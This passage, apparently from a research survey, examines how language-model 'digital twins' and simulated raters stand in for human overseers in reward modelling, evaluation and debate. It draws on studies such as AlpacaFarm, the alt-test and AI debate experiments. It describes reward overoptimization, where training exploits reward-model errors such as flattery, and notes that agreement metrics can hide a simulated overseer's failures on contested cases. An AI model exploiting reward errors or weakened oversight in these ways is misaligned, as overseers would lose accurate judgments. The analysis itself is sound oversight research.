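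Widening the spread of the original predictions from 63% to 93% with random variation would have had a similar effect, reducing the recovered signal to about 2.0 points. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that the extra spread had little to do with the individuals. The fine-tuned twins resemble the shuffled raters from the first section, whose answers are about as varied as the real group's but are matched to the wrong people.

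Fine-tuning made the average answers worse too. The average gap between the twins' mean answer to a question and the human mean grew from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale. A company that checked only the spread of answers would have chosen the fine-tuned model, even though it matched both the averages and the individuals less closely.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, directly widened the distribution of twins' answers to a personality test to match the human one. This consistently weakened the correlation between twins' and people's answers to individual questions. A simulated group may therefore need random variation to resemble a real one, but adding variation unrelated to the real people can't make their twins more faithful to them.

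### New questions

Peng and colleagues' 19 studies are a harder test than most because many of the questions were new and so could not have appeared in the models' training data. The studies covered 164 outcomes, including whether people would share a news article and how they felt about companies using algorithms to choose whom to hire. Each twin's prompt contained about 128,000 characters of the person's earlier answers.

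Across people, the twins' answers had an average correlation of 0.20 with the real answers, which corresponds to about 4% of the variation. Twins given only demographics reached 0.15. On the partial-credit measure, full twins scored 74.8%, demographic twins 74.6%, and a model with no information about the person 73.4%. The long records therefore helped the twins rank people relative to one another, but hardly brought their predictions closer to people's actual answers.

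Simulated twins based on full records can rank people more accurately than twins based on demographics, even if their answers are no closer to each person's own. Suppose Ben rates a request 2 out of 7 and Ana rates it 4. Twins based on demographics might answer 3 for both, which is wrong by one point each time. Twins based on full records might answer 3 for Ben and 5 for Ana. These answers are also wrong by one point each, but they correctly place Ana's rating above Ben's.

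The average answers of the nearly two thousand twins differed from the human averages by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculate that, for a single question, the average answer of about ten randomly chosen people would be roughly as accurate.

Some errors went in a consistent direction. Compared with their human counterparts, twins were more willing to accept hiring by algorithm, saw targeted advertising as less of an intrusion on their privacy, and were more likely to believe that people can be trusted. A company that used these twins to decide whether an AI product respects users' privacy would probably get too favorable an answer.

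The twins were also more rational and better informed than people. In Toubia and colleagues' guessing task, the best strategy was to always choose the more likely outcome. About 30% of people did so, compared with all of the twins. This might be an improvement in an overseer, since a simulated Ben who avoids a common mistake could reach better verdicts than the real one. But about 45% of people refused a hypothetical vaccine that carried a 5% risk of death and prevented a flu with a 10% death rate, compared with only 4% of twins. A developer who used the twins to learn how the public weighs harm from acting against harm from doing nothing would get the wrong answer.

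Newer models have improved on some of this. When Zhang and Ma repeated Toubia and colleagues' test with six other models, DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11 of 16 known patterns in human decisions, while the others reproduced five to seven. But the models' overall accuracy was still only 67.8% to 72.0%, and their correlations with people's answers on individual questions were mostly below 0.30.

### Unusual people

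A company is likely to simulate a particular person because that person's judgment is unusual, and a digital twin that drifts towards the average will fail to reproduce what is unusual about it. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four models could imitate 125 Facebook users. Each model read each user's posts and filled in a personality questionnaire as that user, and the researchers compared the resulting scores with the user's own.

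After reading the posts, GPT-4 estimated openness to new experiences, scored from 1 to 5, with an average error of 0.50 points. Gemma and Llama, two much smaller models, had an average error of 0.47 without reading any posts. Drawing a score at random from a large reference population gave an error of 0.68, but GPT-4's advantage over that random draw may not have come from the posts.

GPT-4's error also varied widely between users. It was about 0.2 for the most open quarter, 0.4 for the middle half, and 1.1 for the least open quarter. The typical user scored 4.25 for openness, so a model that rated everyone as very open would have produced much the same pattern.

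Some of this is unavoidable, because a forecaster with little information about someone should guess close to the average, and will then make larger errors about unusual people. But cautious guessing isn't the whole explanation, because for the least open users GPT-4 did worse than random draws from the reference population. All four models are old and, apart from GPT-4, small, so these results don't show what current models could do with the same posts.

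### Where twins do better

The best evidence for digital twins comes from Park and colleagues' 2026 revision of their study, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, a far newer model than those in most of the other tests. It also includes the comparison that earlier work had lacked. For 150 questions from the General Social Survey, always giving the most common answer matched 59.3% of people's answers. The other results were:

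| Prediction method | Share of answers matched |
|---|---|
| Twin with demographics only | 60.4% |
| Twin with an interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with earlier survey answers | 69.3% |
| Twin with both | 72.8% |
| Fine-tuned model with both | 75.2% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

The twins with both kinds of information closed two thirds of the gap between the accuracy of guessing the most common answer and the rate at which people agree with themselves. They agreed with their own person 73% of the time and with a simulation of no particular person 64% of the time. For the demographic twins, these figures were 61% and 75%. A twin can therefore capture something about an individual that is missing from both the average and a stereotype.

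The spread of the twins' answers also rose, from 70% of the human spread with demographics alone to 87% with interviews and surveys.

The twins did well partly because their prompts often contained information relevant to the questions. The researchers removed survey questions that closely repeated the interview, but the interviews still stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, someone who says they study full time probably has no supervisor at work. This overlap is fair, since a developer who wanted to simulate Ben would also look for relevant records, but the result may not hold for questions that the records don't cover.

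Results were much less encouraging in five games where people could win or lose real money. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins with interviews and surveys had an average error of 0.29, slightly worse than the 0.28 from predicting the average choice for everyone. People's own choices two weeks later differed by only 0.21, so there was something stable to predict. A long interview apparently revealed what people believed about society but not how generous they would be with their own money. This is a reason to prefer records of real decisions over statements of principle when simulating an overseer.

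Three of the study's authors founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of people, and a fourth owns shares in it. They collected the data and did the first analyses before founding the company, but revised the study afterwards.

#### Fine-tuning that helps individuals

Park and colleagues' fine-tuned version of the freely available Qwen3.5-27B seems to contradict the earlier finding that fine-tuning harms individual predictions. It was 75.2% accurate, compared with 69.0% for the same model without fine-tuning, and its group statistics were also closer to those of real people. Fine-tuning probably helped because the training data included other participants' answers to the questions the model was tested on, so it could learn which details in an interview predicted which answer. When the researchers trained it with demographics instead of interviews and surveys, its accuracy was only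 62.2%.

Ahn and colleagues found the same dependence on familiar questions in SocSci210. A model fine-tuned on 170 of the studies explained 7.6% of the variation in deviations within those studies, but only 0.7% in 40 studies not used in its training. A model without this fine-tuning explained 1.8% in the same 40 studies.

Other fine-tuned models have done better on unfamiliar material. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (Ye, Huo and colleagues, 2026) introduced Chiron, which was trained on questionnaire answers, personal writing, experimental results and some synthetic data. Across 29 areas of behavior, Chiron predicted individuals' answers correctly 50.4% of the time, compared with 39.3% to 41.8% for leading general-purpose models. It also outperformed them on new people and on areas that the researchers had left out of its prediction training. Chiron might still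 do no better than guessing the average answer, which other language models often fail to beat.

Chiron's advantage on groups was much larger. Its average error in estimating the size of experimental effects was 0.22 standard deviations, compared with 1.25 or more for the general-purpose models. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports a similar imbalance for two other models. Fine-tuning them on human behavior improved their match to the distribution of people's answers by 46% to 63%, but their predictions of individuals by only 4% to 12%. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, likewise found that digital twins could reproduce average effects but gave little information about which people differed from those averages.

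### How much of the gap could chaos explain?

In Toubia and colleagues' survey, the twins left 94.7% of the variation in people's deviations unexplained. Of that, 38.8 percentage points were noise and 55.9 were stable signal. Even if chaos caused every inconsistency in people's answers, including those from careless clicks and changes of mood, it would account for only about 41% of the unexplained variation. The other 59% persisted when researchers asked people again about four weeks later.

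Chaos may have helped create those stable differences, for example through a chance conversation years ago that made Ben care about privacy. But a developer who wants to simulate him today doesn't have to predict that conversation, because his concern about privacy has lasted and they can learn about it by asking him.

Occasion noise accounted for between two thirds and four fifths of the disagreement in the two labeling tasks from Abercrombie and colleagues' experiment, a larger share than on survey questions about policies or purchases. A simulated rater that missed everything distinctive about a person would therefore lose less accuracy on the labeling tasks. No one has made the same calculation for an expert who reviews an AI agent's actions.

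If experts' judgments resemble the survey answers, a developer who wants a faithful copy of Ben should spend less effort on capturing his general personality and more on collecting his decisions about requests like those the copy will face. Collecting such decisions is feasible for a routine job such as approving deletions. It is much harder for imitative amplification, in which the simulated Bens mostly answer questions the real Ben has never seen.

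## What happens when simulated raters replace people in training and evaluation?

Ratings from language models can train other language models to write answers that people like better. But when Dubois and colleagues compared simulated and human ratings in 2023, human ratings worked best, and simulated raters designed to be as inconsistent as people didn't help at all. The inconsistent raters did predict how training on human ratings would go. A simulated rater therefore needs human inconsistency to make that prediction, but may do better without it when its ratings are used to improve a model.

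### How ratings train a model

Developers usually show a rater two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They use thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a score. The standard method, called the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. An answer that scores one point more than another should win 73% of comparisons. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The reward model then takes over from the raters, and developers train a language model to write answers that it scores highly. A simpler option, best-of-n sampling, has an unchanged language model write n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

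Some of a reward model's scores will be wrong, and a search for high scores tends to find the answers it overrates. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains confident nonsense that the reward model scores above everything else. Best-of-16 sampling returns such an answer 1.6% of the time, and best-of-1,024 returns one 64% of the time. A wider search helps at first, because most high scores are accurate. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the answers' real quality falls, which is called overoptimization. Errors in the reward model can also come from the raters. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) lists flattery and misleading answers among the causes of overoptimization.

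Inconsistent raters make the problem worse. Suppose people prefer one answer 60% of the time, and a random process then reverses a quarter of their choices. That answer now wins 55% of the time. With unlimited data, the reward model would still rank the two answers correctly. But the answer's lead over an even split has halved, and detecting a lead half as large takes about four times as many ratings. With a fixed number of ratings, the reward model learns more chance errors. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes how reward models memorize such errors, which the language model in training then exploits.

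### The AlpacaFarm experiment

Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm for trying out training methods cheaply before paying for human ratings. They trained LLaMA 7B, a small model, on 10,000 examples of good answers, then had it write pairs of answers to another 10,000 instructions. Crowdworkers compared the pairs for about $3,000. The researchers had selected these workers by testing how well they agreed with the researchers' own choices.

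The 13 simulated raters described earlier also compared the pairs. Five of them used GPT-4, four used ChatGPT and four used text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. As a group, they agreed with the majority of three people about as often as a fourth person did. The random reversal of a quarter of their choices applied only to the ratings used for training.

Raters judged each finished model by choosing between its answers to 805 instructions and those of text-davinci-003. The researchers ranked the models once with simulated raters doing both the training and the judging, and once with people doing both. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. Four of the models, including GPT-4, had not been trained in the experiment, which makes this figure less impressive. Without them the correlation was 0.94, and only four of the remaining models had learned from ratings. Those four came out in the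 same order both times, which had a 1 in 24 probability of happening by chance.

The simulation also reproduced overoptimization. With both human ratings and the noisy simulated raters, the models' win rates rose as their reward scores increased, and then fell. With a single GPT-4 prompt set to answer as consistently as possible, win rates never fell. A researcher relying on that rater would have trained for much too long and concluded that best-of-1,024 sampling was much better than PPO, the reinforcement-learning method that did best with human ratings.

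The random reversals were the main reason for the difference. Without them, even the group of 13 raters produced no overoptimization, and adding them to the single GPT-4 prompt seemed to be enough to produce it. However, the researchers wanted to reproduce overoptimization, so they tried reversal rates of 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% and chose the lowest one that produced it. They didn't measure how often the crowdworkers contradicted themselves.

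The simulated raters were probably too noisy. A rater with fixed opinions who reverses a quarter of their choices at random gives the same answer twice only 62.5% of the time, while people in the retests described earlier did so 68% to 74% of the time. Dubois and colleagues' measurements also suggest too much noise. A single choice differed from the majority of three others 43% of the time for the noisy simulated raters, 35% for people, and 10% for the single GPT-4 prompt.

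Chaos in individual brains would not prevent this use of simulated raters. A random-number generator determined which judgments were reversed, so the simulation could show when training would start to go wrong without predicting which comparisons a particular person would get wrong.

### Why the less realistic rater trained a better model

Dubois and colleagues then asked people to judge models that had learned from different raters, all trained with PPO.

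| Source of the ratings used in training | Wins against text-davinci-003, as judged by people |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 44% |
| 13 simulated raters with random reversals | 43% |
| One consistent GPT-4 rater | 50% |
| People | 55% |

With 805 comparisons, chance typically shifts each figure by about 1.8 points, so the noisy simulated raters produced no detectable improvement, while GPT-4 produced a clear one. Another training run might have given somewhat different results.

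A simulation meant to predict how training will go has to include the problems that arise when people supply the ratings, including their inconsistency, or its forecast will be too optimistic. But when the simulated ratings are themselves the training signal, there is no reason to include these mistakes, because randomly reversed judgments only make the reward model less accurate. A developer could sensibly use noisy simulated raters to decide when to stop training on human ratings, and a consistent simulated rater to produce ratings for training.

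Noise can't explain all the results in the table, though. People were much less consistent than GPT-4, yet the model trained on their ratings was the best. This is probably because their errors were scattered around what people actually prefer, while GPT-4 made some of the same errors every time. The majority choice of four simulated raters differed from that of four people on more than a third of comparisons, even though taking a majority averages out some of the noise. Because only scattered errors average out, GPT-4 may be the better choice for a developer unless the developer can afford many human ratings.

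The people who judged the models were also crowdworkers, so the test favored models that had learned what crowdworkers like. They chose the longer answer 62% of the time, and the simulated raters did so 64% of the time. Best-of-16 sampling raised the average answer length from 278 to 570 characters. The simulated raters also had their own biases toward the first answer they were shown, which the researchers corrected by randomizing the order, and toward answers written by the same model doing the rating.

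### Does this hold for newer models?

AlpacaFarm used simple instructions and trained models that were tiny by current standards and far less capable than GPT-4. A developer training the most capable model in existence has no stronger model to use as a rater, a limitation that Dubois and colleagues acknowledge.

Later researchers have mostly adopted AlpacaFarm's noise without checking whether it is realistic. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) and *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) both reversed 25% of the labels, and *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) still reversed labels at random in experiments that included models with 8 billion parameters. Real people contradict themselves mostly when two answers are similar in quality. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*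 (2025) therefore also tested a version in which reversals are more likely for such pairs. This noise should do less damage, because mixing up two nearly equal answers matters little, while uniform reversals also affect choices between a good answer and a dangerous one.

At least one forecast made with simulated raters of this more realistic type has been successful. In *DxHF*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) designed a rating screen that splits long answers into separate claims and links the similar ones. They first tested the idea on simulated raters with adjustable error rates, and the results suggested it would help mainly when a rater was unsure. When 160 people then compared answers, the new screen improved their accuracy, measured as agreement with the choices recorded in an existing dataset, by 4.7% overall and by 6.4% when they were unsure. Each comparison took 18 seconds longer.

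Some recent evidence also suggests that simulated raters can still tell which training method is better. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026), four people repeated part of a language model's evaluation and favored the same method as the model in all six comparisons. If each comparison had even odds of agreement, they would match the model on all six by chance only once in 64 tries.

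#### AI ratings as a training signal

Human ratings were once the only practical way to train a reward model, but Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that this quickly changed as AI models improved. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) used a large language model to score answers from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. Training on randomly chosen pairs of these answers raised a model's accuracy on school math problems from 75.8% to 78.2%. Those problems have known answers, so a bias shared by the rater and the test can't explain this improvement. The largest gain, 7.7 percentage points, was on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers. Such a shared bias may partly explain that gain, although the model also had the most room to improve on that test.

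AI can also correct human ratings. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the human choices that its model disagreed with, 25% of those in a dataset of conversations and 20% in a dataset of summaries. Models trained on the revised choices improved more than models trained on the originals. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people working without AI tools reached agreement rates of 81% and 76% on two sets of comparisons. Language models whose labels people curated reached 87% and 77%, and 93% and 84% when the process also retrieved relevant examples. The advantage was largest on tasks with objective answers, where models can use tools to check facts that human raters may not know.

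AI ratings contain errors too. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates the share of wrong labels in public datasets and finds them in both human and AI ratings, with a share close to 50% in the worst dataset.

### Simulated users and students

An assistant needs to do well over a whole conversation, so some researchers now simulate the user as well as the rating. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) trained models to simulate users, using about 130,000 real conversations with ChatGPT. Before writing the user's next message, the simulated user rates the assistant's last reply from 1 to 5 and notes what was wrong with it. The real users hadn't left ratings, so Gemini 3.1 Pro inferred them from the conversations.

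The simulated users' ratings of 909 other conversations had a correlation of 0.38 to 0.40 with real people's ratings, depending on the size of the model. The correlation was 0.24 to 0.34 for models that had only been instructed to act as a user.

They then used the ratings to train a small assistant and tested it on tasks with detailed checklists. Before training, the assistant met 28.8% of the requirements. Training with the smallest of the new simulated users raised this to 41.4%, and training with a model of the same size that had only been prompted to act as a user raised it to 40.5%. The new simulated user's ratings correlated better with real people's (0.38, versus 0.24 for the prompted model), but the final results differed by less than one percentage point.

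One explanation is that training can work with quite inaccurate ratings, as long as they are right on average about what makes a reply better. Another is that the checklists miss much of what users care about. The experiment can't distinguish between these, because Gemini 3.1 Pro, not a person, judged the trained assistants. Gemini had also supplied the ratings that the simulated users learned from.

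*How Well Can LLMs Simulate Real Learner Evaluations of Educational Feedback?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated ratings with those of 321 Japanese high-school students. The students had answered biology questions and rated AI-written feedback on their answers for qualities such as clarity. When GPT-5 had no information about the students, its average scores for different types of feedback correlated at 0.64 with the students' averages. Adding personality traits raised the correlation for Gemini 3.5 Flash from 0.43 to 0.71 but lowered it for Gemini 2.5 Flash from 0.53 to 0.10.

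For individual students, correlations were often only about 0.1. Showing the model six other ratings by the same student raised the correlation in every case, to 0.48 at best. But these examples often made the larger models' rankings of feedback types less accurate. A developer may therefore need one prompt to predict which type of feedback students generally prefer and another to predict what a particular student will think.

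The simulated students also overrated feedback that was very detailed or full of symbols. An AI tutor trained on their ratings would probably learn to write more of it, even though real students liked it less.

### Replacing one member of a panel

A more cautious option is to replace only one of the human raters. Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, using 631 answers by German economics and medical students, which two to five people had graded on a total of 103 criteria. For 91 of the criteria, agreement among the graders was at least as high when the best available combination of model and prompt replaced one person.

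Baumartz and colleagues also used the alt-test, which checks whether an AI rater matches the rest of a panel better than a human member does. *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers leave out each person in turn, then compare that person's answers and the AI's with everyone else's. The AI passes if it is closer in more than half of the cases. Baumartz and colleagues' AI raters passed on 90 of the 103 criteria.

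Part of this success may be luck, because the researchers tried 523 prompt configurations across 15 models, and the best of so many can look good by chance. A school would therefore need to check its chosen grader on new answers. Baumartz and colleagues say that checking against human grades remains necessary. They also cite earlier studies in which language models gave lower grades than people did.

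The alt-test favors raters who agree with the rest of the panel. For example, Ana usually refuses requests to email the whole customer list, and she is right to, but Ben and Chloe usually approve them. An AI that also approves them will match Ben and Chloe better than Ana does, so the test counts in favor of replacing her. If the company replaced her with the AI, the panel would agree more often and make worse decisions.

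### AI judges with human beliefs

People's beliefs affect their judgments, so some researchers give AI judges human beliefs. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) cautions that AI judges may be poor substitutes for people on subjective questions, where those beliefs matter most. Two experiments have compared AI and human judges of debates between AI systems.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. The participants judged factual claims correctly 63.2% of the time before following debates about them and 70.1% of the time afterward. The researchers then gave GPT-4o each person's age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19, and had it judge the same claims. It was right 78.5% of the time when the debaters also had this information, and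 69.8% of the time without any personal information.

The personal details made the AI judges more accurate but no more likely to agree with the people they represented. In debates, an AI judge agreed with the matching person 66.1% of the time, compared with 67.9% for a judge without the details. Given how accurate the people and the personalized judges were, they would agree about 61% of the time even if their errors were independent, so most of the agreement comes from both being right. Such judges might be good overseers, but their verdicts are weak evidence of how a skeptical person would respond to a debate.

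*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), a newer experiment, found very different results. About half of its 507 participants, who were spread across five conditions, started with a false belief about a topic such as supersonic airliners. In the main debate condition, reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The experiment also used AI judges instructed to hold either the true or the false belief. Among the judges told to hold the false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%.

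A developer who tested debate only on Claude Sonnet 4 would have concluded that it doesn't help, although it helped people considerably. Some of the difference may come from the instructions, which told the judges to answer from the assigned point of view but also to change their minds if they heard strong reasons. A real person with a false belief has no such conflicting instructions and usually doesn't know the right answer. Without assigned beliefs, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85.3% of the time before the debate, so assigning it a false belief hid knowledge it already had. Newer models have overtaken all these judges and might behave differently.

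### Losing minority judgments

Replacing inconsistent people with a consistent simulated rater can remove real disagreement along with the noise. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a detailed answer that one user likes and another finds too long. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) cites evidence that even experienced content moderators often disagree about the same material. A single simulated rater would choose one side every time, so a model trained on its ratings would not learn that people disagree.

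AlpacaFarm's random reversals don't solve this problem because they affect every comparison equally, whereas a minority view recurs among the same people or on the same kinds of question. Most of the variety among the 13 simulated raters came from the model each one used. Only two had instructions about style, one to prefer long answers and the other short ones.

Even ratings from real people may not protect a minority. Suppose 70% of raters prefer short answers and 30% prefer detailed ones. The Bradley–Terry model then gives short answers a score 0.85 points higher, and a system that only maximizes the score will always write them. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, with a strength β. If the original model wrote both kinds of answer equally often, then after ideal training the odds of a short answer are

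(0.7 / 0.3)^(1/β)

With β = 1, the model writes short answers 70% of the time, matching the raters' preferences, but with β = 0.1 it writes them 99.98% of the time. Dubois and colleagues used 0.02 for human ratings, although the best results came long before training could reach this limit. The minority's preference can therefore disappear from the model's answers even though it was in the data. To keep it, developers need to record who prefers what, so the model can give different users different answers.

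In oversight, the minority may also be right. If a reward model learns mostly from people like Ben and Chloe, a correction method like the one in *RLTHF* could mark Ana's refusals as mistakes and reverse them. That method improved the average result, but the average can improve even when rare, important objections are lost.

Discussion among AI judges can have the same effect. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and required each panel to agree on an answer. Judges in the minority changed their answer 53.8% of the time, compared with 5.1% for those in the majority, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. When the copies didn't have to agree, minority judges who were right gave in more often (25.8%) than minority judges who were wrong (17.7%). In panels of seven judges drawn from different models, minority judges who were right gave in less often (11.1%)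 than those who were wrong (27.8%).

People did best without reaching a consensus. When their separate answers were combined, with more weight given to confident ones, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before a debate to 65.3% after it. In the groups that talked the question over, the discussion didn't improve accuracy. A company that uses several simulated raters could likewise collect their answers separately and send a case to a person when any rater strongly objects.

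## How can a simulated overseer be tested against the real one?

A developer can have the real person judge some of the same cases as the simulation, but counting how often the two agree is usually a poor test. Even a perfect copy would score badly if the person is inconsistent. A program that gets every difficult case wrong could also score very well if those cases are rare. Better tests exist for each level of fidelity, but rare failures are still hard to rule out, and comparison with the person can't test the simulation on questions the person can't answer.

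### Testing a copy of one person

Testing for trajectory fidelity means checking whether the copy's answers exactly match Ben's. Ben himself would fail this test, since he repeats his own answer about deleting log files only 52% of the time. The test is fair only for clear-cut requests that he would refuse on any day. If the copy approves one of those, chaos can't explain the difference.

Person-level fidelity is about probabilities, and a single answer can't reveal a probability. To measure Ben's approval rate on one request to within five percentage points, a developer would need about 370 independent answers from him. The debate theorem described earlier requires probabilities accurate to about a tenth of a percentage point, and checking one of them would take around a million answers.

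It is much easier to have Ben judge many different requests, say 500, once each. For each request, the simulation either outputs a probability of approval or runs 100 times while the developer counts the approvals. The squared penalty introduced earlier is lowest on average when these probabilities are correct, even though Ben answers each request only once.

To interpret the average penalty, the developer needs to know the best and worst scores to expect. Asking Ben the same questions repeatedly gives the best score. If he approves a request with probability p, the unavoidable penalty is p(1 − p), which is half the probability that two of his answers differ. If he contradicts himself on 20% of repeated requests, the lowest possible average penalty is therefore 0.10. To find the worst score to expect, the developer can predict Ben's answers from the share of other raters who approve each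 request. A simulation that only matches this baseline predicts Ben no better than average opinion does. If the baseline scores 0.18 and the simulation scores 0.14, the simulation has captured half of what could be learned about Ben in particular.

Ben needs to repeat many requests. If he repeats only 100, the lowest possible penalty could plausibly be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.14, so the simulation, with its penalty of 0.14, might already be perfect. The developer should also spread the repeats over several weeks and include batches of requests from a single morning, because otherwise the test would miss Ben's permissive mornings.

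### How high agreement can hide failure

Suppose Ana judges 1,000 requests. She approves 950 routine ones, as everyone does, and refuses 50 contested ones. A program that approves everything agrees with her 95% of the time. If Ana judged the same requests on another day and changed her mind about 10 of the contested ones, she would agree with herself 99% of the time. Dividing 95 by 99, the developer could truthfully report that the program is 96% as consistent with Ana as she is with herself, even though it was wrong on all 50 requests where her judgment mattered.

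A measure that corrects for chance agreement would give this program a score of zero, because someone who approved everything without reading the requests would also agree with Ana 95% of the time. But a program can still score well on such a measure by handling moderately difficult requests correctly, even if it fails on the hardest. It is safer to report results on contested cases separately. The developer should identify these cases before the test, from disagreements among people, and include enough of them to measure the failure rate.

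### Testing a simulated group

To test population-level fidelity, the developer has to compare the whole distributions of real and simulated answers, because two groups can have the same average and spread but different extremes. Suppose 90% of real raters give a request a risk score of 50 out of 100, 5% give it 0, and 5% give it 100. In a simulated group, half the raters answer 34 and half answer 66. Both groups have an average of 50 and a standard deviation of about 16, but nobody in the simulated group gives a score of 100. A company that blocks any request that a rater scores at 100 would block this one if it used the real group and allow it if it used the simulated one. The comparison also needs enough real people to capture rare answers. If 5% of people would object, a sample of 20 has a 36% chance of including none of them.

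Ahn and colleagues measured the skewness of digital twins' answers in Peng and colleagues' studies, which shows whether answers trail off further to one side of the average. Across questions, it had a correlation of 0.40 with the skewness of people's answers. The narrower spread of the twins' answers doesn't explain why the correlation wasn't higher, because when Ahn and colleagues squeezed the human answers to the twins' average and spread, the correlation with the original skewness was still 0.75.

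### The alternative annotator test

The alt-test, which Baumartz and colleagues used on AI graders, is a rule for deciding when a model can replace human raters. Calderon, Reichart and Dror designed it to work with as few as three people and 50 to 100 cases (*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025).

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each judge the same 100 requests. The test first compares the model with Ana by checking, for each request, which of them agrees better with Ben and Chloe. A tie counts for both. Say the model does at least as well as Ana on 84 requests, and she does at least as well as the model on 90. The test subtracts an allowance from Ana's score because human labor costs more. Calderon and colleagues suggest 20 percentage points for experts, 15 for trained raters and 10 for crowdworkers. If Ana is an expert, her score drops from 90% to 70%, and the model wins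 because its 84% is higher by a statistically significant margin. The test then repeats the comparison for Ben and Chloe, correcting for multiple comparisons, and the model passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

With this allowance, a model can pass even if it agrees with the panel less than the experts it replaces do. The allowance may be sensible for labeling restaurant reviews, but a company overseeing a dangerous system would probably not want one.

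Calderon and colleagues also prove that a judge would get a perfect score by always giving the majority's answer to questions with fixed options and the average for numerical ratings. The test therefore rewards something close to mean fidelity, which is why it counts against a dissenter like Ana even when she is right.

The original test suits datasets in which the same people judged every case. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) drop that requirement in *AltRA-Test*. They draw three human answers to each case, replace one with the model's answer, and measure how much agreement among the three answers changes. The model passes if they can be confident that disagreement has risen by less than 10%. They tried 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt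 for each combination.

One of those datasets, a collection of small photographs, has known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check whether the models that passed the test were also accurate. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as a typical person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works on questions with a clear answer. But when people hardly agree with one another, even random answers can pass, and the test can't detect a mistake that the model shares with the human raters.

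A model can also pass with a whole panel but fail with part of it. In a dataset of safety ratings for AI conversations, four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the raters. When they tested 13 demographic groups separately, three of the four failed among Latinx raters. Omar and colleagues also offer a stricter version of the test for developers who want to preserve disagreement, in which a model also fails if it makes the panel agree too much.

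### Running the process both ways

A developer can test outcome fidelity by running the same oversight process once with people and once with the simulation, then comparing the results. A second run with different people shows how much variation to expect. The two human committees at NeurIPS in 2021 disagreed on 23% of papers, so a simulated committee that disagreed with one of them on 23% would match it as closely as the other human committee did.

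Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran such a comparison for simulated customers in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They recruited 451 people to play airline or shop customers dealing with an AI service agent, then had 31 language models play the same customers in the same 165 tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with models. Most of the general-purpose models made the agent's job too easy. The models tended to supply every detail at once, and 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with about 29% of people's.

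The models were also poor at rating the agent. GPT-5.1 rated it more favorably than people did, by 18% of the scale overall and by 55% for how human the agent seemed. When Zhou and colleagues told another model to behave more like the real customers, some of its habits became more realistic, but its results moved further from people's. A developer therefore can't assume that a more lifelike simulation will give more accurate verdicts.

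Even when a simulation matches the overall success rate with real people, it can misjudge an agent on particular kinds of task. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that simulated customers made an agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones, errors that partly cancel in an average. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend testing widely with simulations, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the conclusions hold.

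It may matter most whether simulated and real overseers agree on which oversight method works better. Carro and colleagues found that debate made people more accurate, but advice from a single AI arguing for one answer did not (51% were right before and 49% after). Claude Sonnet 4, judging with assigned beliefs, showed no significant change with either method, so testing it instead of people would not have revealed the difference.

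Another test is to change one detail of a case and see whether the simulated overseer's verdict changes as the real one's would. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The case varied in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy was legally irrelevant but influenced the real judges. It did not influence GPT-4o, which followed precedent. GPT-4o therefore failed to simulate those judges, though it may be an improvement on them. The developer has to decide before the test whether the standard is the person's verdict or the correct one.

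### Correcting many simulated answers with a few real ones

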